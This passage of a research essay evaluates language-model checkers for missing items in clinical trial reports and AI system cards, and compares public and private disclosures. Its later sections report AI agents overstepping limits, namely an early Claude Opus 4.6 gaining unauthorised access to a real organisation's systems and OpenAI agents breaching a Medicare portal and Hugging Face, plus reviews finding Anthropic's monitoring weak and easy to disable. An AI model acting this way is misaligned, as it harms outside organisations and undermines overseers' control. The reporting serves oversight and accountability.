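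The abstract gives sensitivity and specificity but does not define which answer counts as positive. The numbers fit together only if about 15% of the items were positive. In manuscripts that *The BMJ* went on to publish, that is almost certainly the share of missing items. On this reading, the two studies compare as follows:

| Study and model | Missing items flagged | Reported items wrongly flagged | Flags that were right | Overall accuracy |
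|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues: GPT-4 | 81% | 15% | 65% | 84% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues: GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | 54% | 78% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues: GPT-4o mini | 93% | 23% | 58% | 81% |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues: Gemini Advanced 2.0 Flash | 98% | 7% | 70% | 93% |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 1% | 94% | 93% |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues: ChatGPT-4o | 61% | 34% | 23% | 65% |

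Gemini and Claude were almost equally accurate, but Claude missed nearly half of the omitted items and Gemini missed hardly any. However, the items Claude flagged were much more likely to be missing than those Gemini flagged. An editor who wants to find every gap would prefer Gemini, while one who wants to send authors a short list of definite problems would prefer Claude.

Both chatbots' accuracy figures are inflated because they exclude items on which the chatbot gave no decision. Gemini decided 88% of the items and Claude 80%. Of all 1,850 items, Gemini was right on 82% and Claude on 74%. A checker that always answered "reported" would be right on about 85%.

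GPT-4o mini caught more omissions than junior reviewers using COBPeer, who found 86%, and it raised fewer false alarms. The results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different papers and defined omissions differently. False alarms would still be a burden in practice. A typical CONSORT-TM report lacks nine or ten of the 37 items, and GPT-4o mini would flag about nine of those, plus about six that the report includes.

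False alarms also make completeness scores too low. In this example, the model would rate about 59% of the items as reported, when the true figure is 74%. Srinivasan and colleagues then assessed 21,041 trial reports with GPT-4o mini and found that reports from 2010 to 2024 covered 57% of the items. They dropped four difficult items and kept only verdicts that the model rated as high-confidence. This probably reduced the error, but the true share could still be higher.

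That confidence rating may help editors decide which verdicts to check. On the benchmark, GPT-4o mini's F1 for reported items was 0.95 when its confidence rating was high and 0.31 when it was medium. About 91% of verdicts in the large analysis were high-confidence, so a person checking only the doubtful ones would review about one item in eleven.

The least favourable results come from He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*. They tested 16 models on 150 trial reports published between 2020 and 2025. Two methodologists had independently rated each report on 37 CONSORT items, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. In the final ratings, 70% of the items were compliant, 15% non-compliant and 15% not applicable.

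The best models had F1 scores of about 0.88 for compliant items, but none scored above 0.385 for non-compliant ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.166. A program that flagged every item as non-compliant would score 0.26, because it would find all the gaps but be right only 15% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash still reached an overall accuracy of 80.6%, mainly because most items were compliant and it usually classified those correctly.

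These figures warrant some caution because they are inconsistent. The paper describes its overall score as the average of the F1 scores for the three categories. It gives GPT-5 mini an overall score of 0.633, but its category scores allow an average of at most 0.615. An error of that size is still far too small to explain the gap between compliant and non-compliant items.

### Why the results differ so much

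All three studies tested GPT-4o. Its F1 score for missing items was about 0.67 in Srinivasan et al., 0.33 in Di Girolamo et al., and 0.17 in He et al. The choice of model therefore cannot explain this range, although the studies may have used different versions of it.

One likely cause is how the model had to answer. He and colleagues gave it the whole checklist at once and told it to list only the non-compliant and inapplicable items. They counted every item it left out as compliant, even if the model had never checked it. In the other two studies, the model was supposed to give a verdict on every item. The junior reviewers using COBPeer also had to answer every question, and they too found most of the gaps.

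The studies also set different standards for what counts as missing. In CONSORT-TM, an item is missing only if no sentence in the paper addresses it. He et al. also counted inadequately described items as missing. Their models often mistook a description of how researchers generated the random sequence for evidence that they had concealed it. A model that makes this mistake can still do well on papers that don't discuss randomisation in detail.

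Nobody has separated these causes by giving the same model the same papers with two different prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference a better prompt would remove.

Research teams also disagree about the correct answer when a paper doesn't mention an event that may never have happened. Under CONSORT, for example, authors should report important changes to the trial's methods after it began. If a paper mentions none, He and colleagues count the item as non-compliant and criticise models for answering "not applicable". Srinivasan and colleagues criticise their model for treating such items as unreported, because they argue that an event that did not occur leaves nothing to report.

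Neither team can tell from the text whether the methods changed. They would need an explicit statement from the authors, like the one ARRIVE requires about excluded animals.

### Whether models notice absent text

Language models may also have trouble finding omissions more generally. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy missing about 10% of its lines or numbers, then asking them to list exactly what had been removed. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code.

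The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. Scores were lowest on code, where no model exceeded 40%. But when the team inserted foreign sentences into poems instead of removing lines, the three models it tested found nearly all of them, with F1 scores of about 99.5%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism that selects which parts of the input to use by comparing each piece of text with the others. A deleted line leaves nothing to compare. In support, they found that marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may be less useful for finding the last few gaps in a nearly complete paper.

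Checking a trial report is a different task, because the checker has a checklist but no complete original to compare with the paper. A question such as "Does the paper say who was blinded?" may work a little like the placeholder, since it tells the model what to look for. This would be consistent with the better results in studies that required an answer on every item, but nobody has tested the connection.

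AbsenceBench tested models from early 2025 or before, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Its comparison between tasks is more informative, because the same models did well at finding insertions and badly at finding omissions.

### Newer models and disputed answers

The 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues is the most detailed test of a newer model. On 40 articles held back from training, their combination of a sentence classifier and GPT-5 averaged 82% sensitivity and 89% specificity across the 119 questions. They interpret specificity as the ability to detect missing details, but it measures this only roughly because many questions have more than two possible answers.

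A rule shared by the team and the checker also raises the score. If nobody had marked any relevant text for an item, the team recorded the answer automatically, usually as "not reported" or "no text to assess". These automatic answers make up 49% of all answers in the collection. The checker follows the same rule when its classifier finds no text, so many of its matches with the experts involve no judgement by GPT-5.

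*Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial*, an earlier version by Jiang, Ying and colleagues, reports an average F1 score of 0.856 for GPT-4o on the same set of questions. Always choosing the most common answer to each question scored 0.764, so much of a high score can come from guessing.

Finding the right passage was a large part of the task. When GPT-5 received passages selected by experts, its sensitivity rose to 89% and its specificity to 94%. In a small trial with ten questions and ten articles, it read the full text without preselected passages, and its F1 score was only 0.476. Srinivasan and colleagues got good results from full articles, but they asked an easier question, about whole checklist items rather than the details within them. Ten questions are also too few to resolve the apparent conflict.

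An error on one question can also cause an error on the next. When GPT-5 wrongly answered that a paper reported no adjusted analyses, it also wrongly answered the follow-up question about whether the researchers had planned those analyses in advance. It sometimes accepted a confidence interval that belonged to a different number from the one in question.

Experts disagree on many of these answers, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a checker's accuracy. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) tested six older models on 41 trials of medical AI, using the 11 items that the CONSORT-AI extension adds for such trials. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with a published review on 86.5% of the items. Its agreement with the researchers' own ratings was lower, at 81.6%. Agreement between the two sets of human answers had a kappa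 of only 0.65.

That study does not report what share of the missing items the models found. Its "recall" figure uses the formula for precision, so it does not measure sensitivity.

*Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared raters' answers with one another, without designating any as correct. In January 2026, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro assessed 17 rheumatology papers against STROBE, the guideline for observational studies. Five people with different levels of experience did the same, and the comparison also included the checklists that the papers' authors had submitted. On average, the raters agreed on 85% of the items.

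Agreement was perfect on items such as whether a paper had an informative abstract or a summary of its key results. Nearly every paper has these, so they hardly test whether a checker can find gaps. Gemini and the senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict on the item about how the researchers had dealt with patients who dropped out. The models had instructions not to infer anything the paper left unstated, whereas an experienced reader could work out the answer from a table or flow chart.

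It isn't obvious who was right. The question has to be worded so that it's clear whether a reader may infer the answer, as with the unit of analysis in IICARus.

Where the wording leaves room for judgement, each model seems to apply its own standard. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three models the same instructions and the same 20 trial reports:

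| Model | Average completeness score | Reports scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 0 of 20 |

The models agreed on whether a report gave its scientific background, and disagreed most on whether it said why the trial had ended. The team counted items that did not apply as unfulfilled, which lowered the scores and may have widened the differences. Nobody rated the reports by hand, so the study cannot show which model was most accurate. But a journal with a pass mark of 90% would have accepted a quarter of these reports or none, depending on the model it used.

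Running a checker twice does not solve this problem. ChatGPT-5.2 gave nearly the same answers each time when Bilgin and colleagues repeated their assessment, but a model can be consistently too strict or too lenient. A journal therefore has to compare the model's answers with those of trained readers, separately for reported and missing items.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well find more omissions with fewer false alarms. Even with better models, human experts would still disagree about what counts as reported.

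### What authors do with the feedback

None of these accuracy studies sent the results to authors. The best-known experiment that did was at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that requires authors to complete a checklist and justify their answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes how authors volunteered 234 papers to have a language model review their checklist answers before the 2024 conference.

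In a survey afterwards, more than 70% of the authors who responded found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers. Some of the papers resubmitted to the assistant had substantial changes that matched its feedback. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the feedback improved reporting, because the experiment had no control group and authors who volunteer for such a test are probably more willing than most to improve their papers.

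Authors' complaints resembled the checkers' errors in the medical studies. Of 52 responses about problems with the assistant, 20 mentioned inaccurate feedback and 14 said it was too strict.

The team also found that they could improve a paper's ratings by giving the assistant fabricated justifications. This weakness matters little when authors use a checker privately to improve their own work, but much more if publication depends on a good result, because authors then have a reason to cheat. Accepting only passages from the paper itself as evidence would make this harder, although authors could still put the false statement in the paper.

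## Running a checker on a system card

Several teams have built software that scores AI documentation against a checklist. None has published the share of missing items that its software finds in a frontier developer's system card, which is the figure a certifier would need most. Tests on related documents suggest that language models are good at collecting relevant passages but less reliable at judging whether a passage discloses enough. A checker can therefore save a reader much of the searching, but a card with no flags may still be incomplete.

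### AI Transparency Atlas

*AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, used automated scoring to assess the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Its checklist has eight sections, such as training data, intended use and safety evaluation. The paper reports 23 subsections, but its full list contains 36. For each subsection, the software searches the web for public documents, including system cards, technical reports and blog posts. Three language models then independently label the results "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used.

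Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the score. The 50 models together lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200), followed by hallucinations (124) and child safety (116).

Leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%. The paper reports no comparison with human scores, so this figure is untested. It calls the system validated, but only in the sense that the software ran successfully on many kinds of model.

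Experts have given some of the same companies much lower scores. In the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 points out of 100 and placed Anthropic in a group of seven companies that averaged 36. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because about a third of the index covers the data, labour and computing power behind a model, and another third how people use it. The index also scored Grok 3, but by the time of the Atlas, xAI had published a card for Grok 4.1 with tests of refusals and dangerous knowledge.

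More importantly, the two differ in how much a developer has to write to earn the points. The Atlas has a single item for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, worth 5% of the score, while STREAM has 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests alone. A card could earn the full 5% for a section that looks detailed and still fail half of STREAM's criteria. The card for Claude Opus 4 failed half of them even on its best-documented test. A score of 80% on the Atlas is therefore better evidence that a developer covers the expected topics than that it reports its tests fully.

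A vote among three models helps only if they make different mistakes. If each model wrongly rates a vague statement as "detailed" 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time. If all three make mistakes on the same statements, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time, and the unanimous vote looks more trustworthy than it is.

### Evaluation Cards

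The Evaluation Cards website, by Reuel and colleagues, includes a simpler check that requires no judgement about wording. For each test result, the software checks whether certain database fields contain a value. It always requires the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. When the model acts as an agent, it also requires details such as the limits on the run.

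The site covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 model-benchmark-metric combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. The site had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

A field can be empty even if the developer reported the setting. The site gets its results from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, so a temperature that appears only in a card's footnote counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database. *ES-Trace* describes another tool that listed the energy use of the model OLMo 2 7B as missing. The tool had found the model's technical paper, which gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours, but had not read it. The 0.0% for developers may partly reflect how their results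 reached the database.

The site is more useful for comparing sources. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold. A reader who sees such a difference can ask the organisations about their settings.

### How checkers compare with people

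Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent against their own team while preparing the Transparency Index. For six companies that had not submitted reports, the agent searched official websites and documents for information on each of the 100 indicators. Researchers then compared what it found with what they had found themselves:

| Part of the index | Indicators where the agent missed information (average per company) | Indicators where it found more |
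|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model and its release | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use after release | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 indicators | 8 | 13 |

The agent did best where the information was scattered over many web pages. It did worst on the resources used to build a model, which the team attributes to the need to read a few documents, such as model cards, in depth. Checking a system card also requires reading a long document closely.

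The agent also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, and the team often needed expert knowledge to recognise them. In a completeness check, overlooking a relevant passage produces a false alarm, while accepting an irrelevant one hides an omission. The table counts only overlooked passages, so it does not show what share of omissions the agent would catch. The team did not use the agent's scores in the published index.

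*ES-Trace*, which covers the ethical sourcing of models that write code, compares a checker with human scorers more directly. A language model answers five yes-or-no questions about each topic and must supply a passage for every "yes". On a sample of 230 document-topic pairs, its scores exactly matched the human scores 69% of the time, while two people matched each other 79% of the time. The checker came fairly close to human performance, but exact agreement doesn't distinguish missed omissions from false alarms.

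*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a related legal task. The models and a team of legal experts rated 120 excerpts of technical documentation from 1 to 5 for how likely the described system was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed closely with the experts' median rating, with a kappa of 0.863, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Some other models were far too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower.

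A lenient checker will tend to miss omissions, and telling it to be strict may not fix this. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", its ratings became less lenient but matched the experts' ratings worse on every other measure. A language model wrote the excerpts under instructions to include specific violations, so they were probably easier to judge than real documentation. The researchers warn that developers could write their documentation to suit the model that will assess it.

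Checkers are more dependable on plain facts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses a language model to extract test settings from thousands of academic papers, cites a study in which GPT-4o and o1 were 85.9% to 100% accurate on objective reporting items. Checking whether a system card states a temperature or a number of questions is similarly objective, but deciding whether it describes its elicitation fully takes judgement. No published study appears to have measured how well a checker makes that judgement on system cards. Most of the models in these tests are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

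### What makes system cards hard to check

A trial report usually describes one experiment, but a system card can describe dozens of tests on several versions of a model. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues report in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* that OpenAI's card for GPT-3 was one page long in 2020 and its card for GPT-5 had about 60 pages in 2025. The GPT-5 card covers six models and configurations but gives details mainly for two of them. A checker can easily attribute one test's number of questions to another test, or one model version's results to another version. *ES-Trace* found mismatches of this kind between documents and models, partly because developers use one document for a whole family of models.

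Some information is outside the card's text. A confidence interval may appear only as an error bar in a chart, which text-only software will miss. Other details are in linked papers. When *ES-Trace* read only the model cards, the average score was 1.77 out of 5, and when it also followed the cards' references, the average rose to 2.82. Including the references also reversed the apparent trend among large changes between releases, from 14 declines in disclosure and 7 improvements to 7 declines and 16 improvements.

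A checker that counts linked papers would overstate a card's STREAM score, though, because STREAM gives no credit for information outside the card. A user has to decide whether to check what the developer disclosed anywhere or only what a reader can learn from the card.

Vague wording causes a different problem, because a sentence on the right topic can look like an answer. Khuu and colleagues manually collected 74 claims about safety and abilities from the GPT-5 card and identified 22 requirements the claims were meant to satisfy. For the requirement on emotional dependency on the model, the card described an intention to do further research but gave no measurable behaviour or evidence. A checker would probably accept this if it tested only whether the card addresses emotional dependency, but should reject it if it required a test result.

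The researchers also had to define several terms themselves, including "safeguard" and "violent attack", because the card did not. For the requirements on dangerous capabilities, they had to consult OpenAI's separate safety framework. A model that fills such gaps from its general knowledge may treat an item as reported even though a reader could not find the answer in the card.

Deciding whether an item applies can be harder than finding it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had two people code AI evaluation documents for how they addressed test answers leaking to a model. On the 29 documents in the main analysis, kappa between the two coders ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across individual questions. When one coder repeated the work, kappa between that coder's two sets of answers was 0.84. The two coders mostly disagreed about when a question applied, much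 less about what a document stated. A checker can hardly be accurate on such questions, because there is no settled answer for it to match.

The Atlas has no label for items that do not apply, so an image recognition model that cannot hold a conversation would lose points for lacking a test of flattery. Angulo and colleagues, by contrast, accept "unknown" as a valid entry on their disclosure form, so that a developer can admit not knowing whether test answers leaked.

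### A procedure for checking a card

The following procedure combines the safeguards from these studies. No trial has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the items before reading the card. Split each one into questions with a factual answer, such as "How many questions did the test contain?", and write down when each question applies. Decide which items are essential and how to score partial answers.
2. Save the card and every document it points to, with dates and version numbers. Keep linked documents separate, so that it is possible to score the card alone and the whole set.
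3. Ask about one item and one test at a time. Require a verdict on every item ("reported", "partly reported", "missing", "does not apply" or "unclear") and an exact quotation with its page number for every "reported" or "partly reported".
4. Use ordinary software to confirm that each quotation is in the document. Send every "missing", "does not apply" and "unclear" verdict to a person, who searches the card for the item, including its charts and appendices.
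5. Have trained readers score a sample of cards without seeing the checker's answers. Calculate the sensitivity for omissions and the false alarm rate from this sample, separately for each type of item if there are enough cases.

The instructions for the third step should also forbid guessing. When *Frontier Lag* asks its model for the date of an evaluation, the prompt rules out substitutes such as the paper's publication date or the evaluated model's release date. A checker for system cards needs similar rules, such as a ban on filling in the number of questions from its memory of a published benchmark.

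*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) applied much of this procedure to a related problem. It compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks to see which changes to their commitments the developers had announced. A language model produced 710 rows of judgements with supporting quotations, and 2,130 automatic checks compared the quoted text with the source documents. As Zhu points out, these checks prove only that the quotations are accurate, so a quotation may still not support the judgement it accompanies.

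Zhu then reviewed 244 of the rows, about a third, including every material change on which the model had reported low confidence. Zhu changed 60 codes, 46 of them to "partially announced", a category added only after the model's first pass. Settling the categories earlier would have avoided much of this work.

A spot check of 45 of the remaining 466 rows led to one more correction. That is reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, or about 55 rows. No second person coded the rows independently, so the study does not measure how often another expert would have disagreed with Zhu.

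The sample for the last step needs enough missing items to estimate the checker's sensitivity precisely. If readers find 30 missing items and the checker flagged 18 of them, its sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 77%. If it flagged 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Both intervals treat the items as independent, so they are likely too narrow when many items come from the same card. A team that cannot find enough omissions could delete passages from copies of well-documented cards, but a clean deletion is probably easier to detect than a vague sentence.

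The sample should also resemble the cards the checker will assess. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested its tools on 48 cards from leading repositories and acknowledges that the tools may perform differently on less carefully written cards. Likewise, a checker validated on Anthropic's long cards may not work as well on another company's five-page card.

### What a checker's result is worth

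Suppose a checker catches 60% of omissions and wrongly flags 5% of reported items. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for system cards. In the medical studies where checkers had to judge every item, they caught between 56% and 98% of omissions and wrongly flagged between 1% and 34% of reported items.

The checker assesses two cards on 20 applicable items. One card lacks nine of them, as o3's did for the ProtocolQA test under STREAM, and the other lacks two. On average, the results would be:

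| | Card with 9 missing items | Card with 2 missing items |
|---|---|---|
| Missing items flagged | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Reported items wrongly flagged | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 57% |
| Share of unflagged items that are missing | 26% | 4% |
| Chance of flagging every missing item | 1% | 36% |

On the first card, 91% of the checker's flags are right (5.4 / (5.4 + 0.55)). It leaves 14.05 items unflagged on average, and 3.6 of these (26%) are missing from the card. On the second card, only 57% of its flags are right, because that card has fewer omissions to find and more reported items that can set off false alarms. As a developer improves its cards, a growing share of the same checker's flags will therefore be wrong.

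The checker's chance of catching all nine omissions is 0.6⁹, or about 1%, if its misses are independent. Misses may well come in groups, for instance because a developer describes several items in the same vague style. In the extreme case, where the checker either catches all nine or misses them all, the chance would be 60%. For a 90% chance of catching all nine with independent misses, the checker would need a sensitivity of about 98.8%.

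Certification with a pass mark has a similar problem. The first card reports 11 of the 20 items, so its true completeness score is 55%. The checker would give it 70% on average, because it counts the omissions it misses as reported items. A regulator with a pass mark of 70% would accept such a card about half the time.

Even a result with no flags is weak evidence that nothing is missing. A complete card gets no flags 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), since any of its 20 items could set off a false alarm. A card with one missing item gets no flags 15% of the time (0.4 × 0.95¹⁹). If half of all cards are complete and the other half are each missing one item, a result with no flags raises the probability that a card is complete from 50% to only about 70%.

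Having a person review the flags removes false alarms but does not catch the omissions that the checker accepted. To certify a card, someone also has to read the quotation behind every "reported" verdict and decide whether it answers the question. This is quicker than searching 200 pages. If that reader caught 80% of the wrongly accepted items (again an assumption), the combined sensitivity would rise from 60% to 92%, but the chance of finding all nine omissions would still be only 47%.

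A regulator can rely on a checker much more safely to send a card back than to approve it. If a person confirms that one required item is missing, the card is incomplete, even if the checker overlooked other omissions. Approval requires a verdict on all 20 items, so a person has to take responsibility for each verdict. A certificate should list the items, documents and versions that this person checked, and give the checker's measured sensitivity if the person relied on it for any item.

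## Finding what the text does not reveal

To find a test that a document never mentions, readers need a second record of the same work, written before the authors knew the results or for a different reader, such as a regulator. Medical researchers have compared such records with published papers and found large differences, even in journals that endorse CONSORT. Fewer such records exist for the work that system cards describe, and developers control most of them.

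### Outcomes promised and outcomes published

A trial's outcomes are what researchers measure to see what the treatment does, such as deaths within a year or scores on a pain scale. If a treatment has no effect and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Publishing only that outcome would mislead readers. Trial registers guard against this by having researchers list their outcomes in a dated public entry before the trial begins. CONSORT allows changes to the list if researchers declare and explain them in the paper.

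Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five endorsed CONSORT. For each of the 67 trials, the team looked for a protocol from before the trial began. If there was none, they used the last version of the registry entry from before that date. They then searched the paper and its appendices for every promised outcome, which took one to seven hours per trial.

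The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes (the main ones a trial sets out to measure) and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also reported 365 unplanned outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The team counted a change as correct if the paper declared it, so these figures cover only undisclosed changes.

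Goldacre and colleagues did not judge why authors changed their outcomes, and some changes may have been justified. But they cite a systematic review in which switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials checked for this pattern.

Finding the discrepancies rarely led to a prompt correction. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received, while *The Lancet* published 16 of 20 after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report.

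### Reports written for regulators

Drug companies also write regulators a much longer account of each trial, called a clinical study report. Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues (2013), in *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, compared 101 of these reports with the public information on the same trials. The reports were generally confidential at the time, but the team worked at the German institute that assesses drugs for the public health system and had obtained them from manufacturers.

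They examined 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients. They counted an outcome as completely reported if the document gave enough data to include it in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials.

| Outcomes | Complete in the confidential report | Complete in a journal article or public registry |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Symptoms | 78% | 30% |
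| Serious adverse events | 88% | 51% |
| Side effects of special interest for the drug | 84% | 27% |

Journal articles alone gave complete information on only 23% of the outcomes. Part of the gap between public sources and the confidential reports arose because 15 trials had no public report. Assuming those trials had an average number of outcomes, public sources gave complete information on about 46% of the outcomes in the other 86 trials, still far below the share in the confidential reports.

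Manufacturers submitted these reports voluntarily, so the sample may not be typical. The reports date from 1989 to 2010, and many predate the American law on posting results, so the gap may have narrowed. But the missing information could change medical conclusions. Wieseler and colleagues mention the antidepressant reboxetine and the flu drug Tamiflu, for which data from study reports challenged and partly reversed conclusions based on published evidence.

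Omissions can also be found by comparing an article with a public record of the same study. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared registry entries with journal articles for 202 trials that had both. The registry reported serious adverse events completely for 99% of the trials, and the articles did so for 63%. Missing data cannot explain most of the gaps in the articles, because the registry had the figures for those trials.

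### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

For AI models, the closest equivalent to a confidential study report is the private version of a developer's risk report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has read several of Anthropic's. Risk reports cover many of the same models and safeguards as system cards, so the differences between the private and public versions show the kinds of facts outsiders may be missing.

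*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

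According to the public report, the monitoring does not cover all use of AI agents and is simple to disable. Anthropic gave the details only in the private version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data, which is a plausible reason for leaving them out of a system card. That reason does not apply to the general conclusion that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. METR published that conclusion without explaining how to evade the monitoring.

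METR found another difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, concerning how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version, from August, described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

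The public sentence was compatible with the central estimate, and a checker would probably have counted the item as reported, but it gave readers a firmer answer than Anthropic had. Adding "but we may already exceed it" would not have helped competitors speed up their research, so the usual reasons for secrecy do not explain the omission well. Anthropic may have considered the shorter sentence a fair summary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

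METR published that review together with a broader study based on much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

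METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its analysis of benchmark scores, which had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate. But other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so readers cannot confirm the report's conclusion from the scores alone. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

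### Incidents disclosed after a card

When a developer discloses an incident months after publishing a card, the card was not necessarily incomplete. The incident may have happened after publication, or the developer may not have known about it yet. Cases from 2026 include developers who did not know about an incident and developers who may have known but said nothing.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered the incident only in August. The company had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found three similar incidents, but the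 search missed some transcripts, which staff came across while assembling material to share with METR.

The original card for Opus 4.6 could not have described the incident unless someone had read the transcript, and Anthropic did not know what was in it. The incident came to light partly because an outsider was about to see the evidence.

A gap in Anthropic's safeguards is harder to judge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. A card that described the filters without mentioning the gap would have looked complete. The earliest cards could have mentioned the gap only if Anthropic had already noticed it. If Anthropic had noticed by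 April, when the gap ended, the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have included it.

The same risk report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that Anthropic does not plan to release. Checking cards could not have revealed this, because developers normally publish a card only when they release a model.

OpenAI has disclosed a longer series of incidents. *Fortune* reported that by October 16, 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. A system card could have described one of these incidents only if it covered the model involved and was published after OpenAI discovered the incident. Outsiders could tell whether a card omitted a known incident if each disclosure gave the date of the incident,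 the date of discovery and the model version.

Even then, the developer would be the only source for those dates. In July 2026, METR published a proposal for outside investigations after such incidents, covering the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how to share the findings. METR has since briefly investigated one incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

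### The developers' case for withholding information

Some details in a card could help people misuse a model, so McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave them out. Even describing a test's topic can alert attackers to a method they had overlooked.

Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test if they end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic decided to keep information about its monitoring weaknesses out of training data because of a related worry, that a future model could learn how to avoid being caught.

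The third reason is competition. Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercial information from rivals. Slowing down competitors could make the world safer, but it also benefits Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

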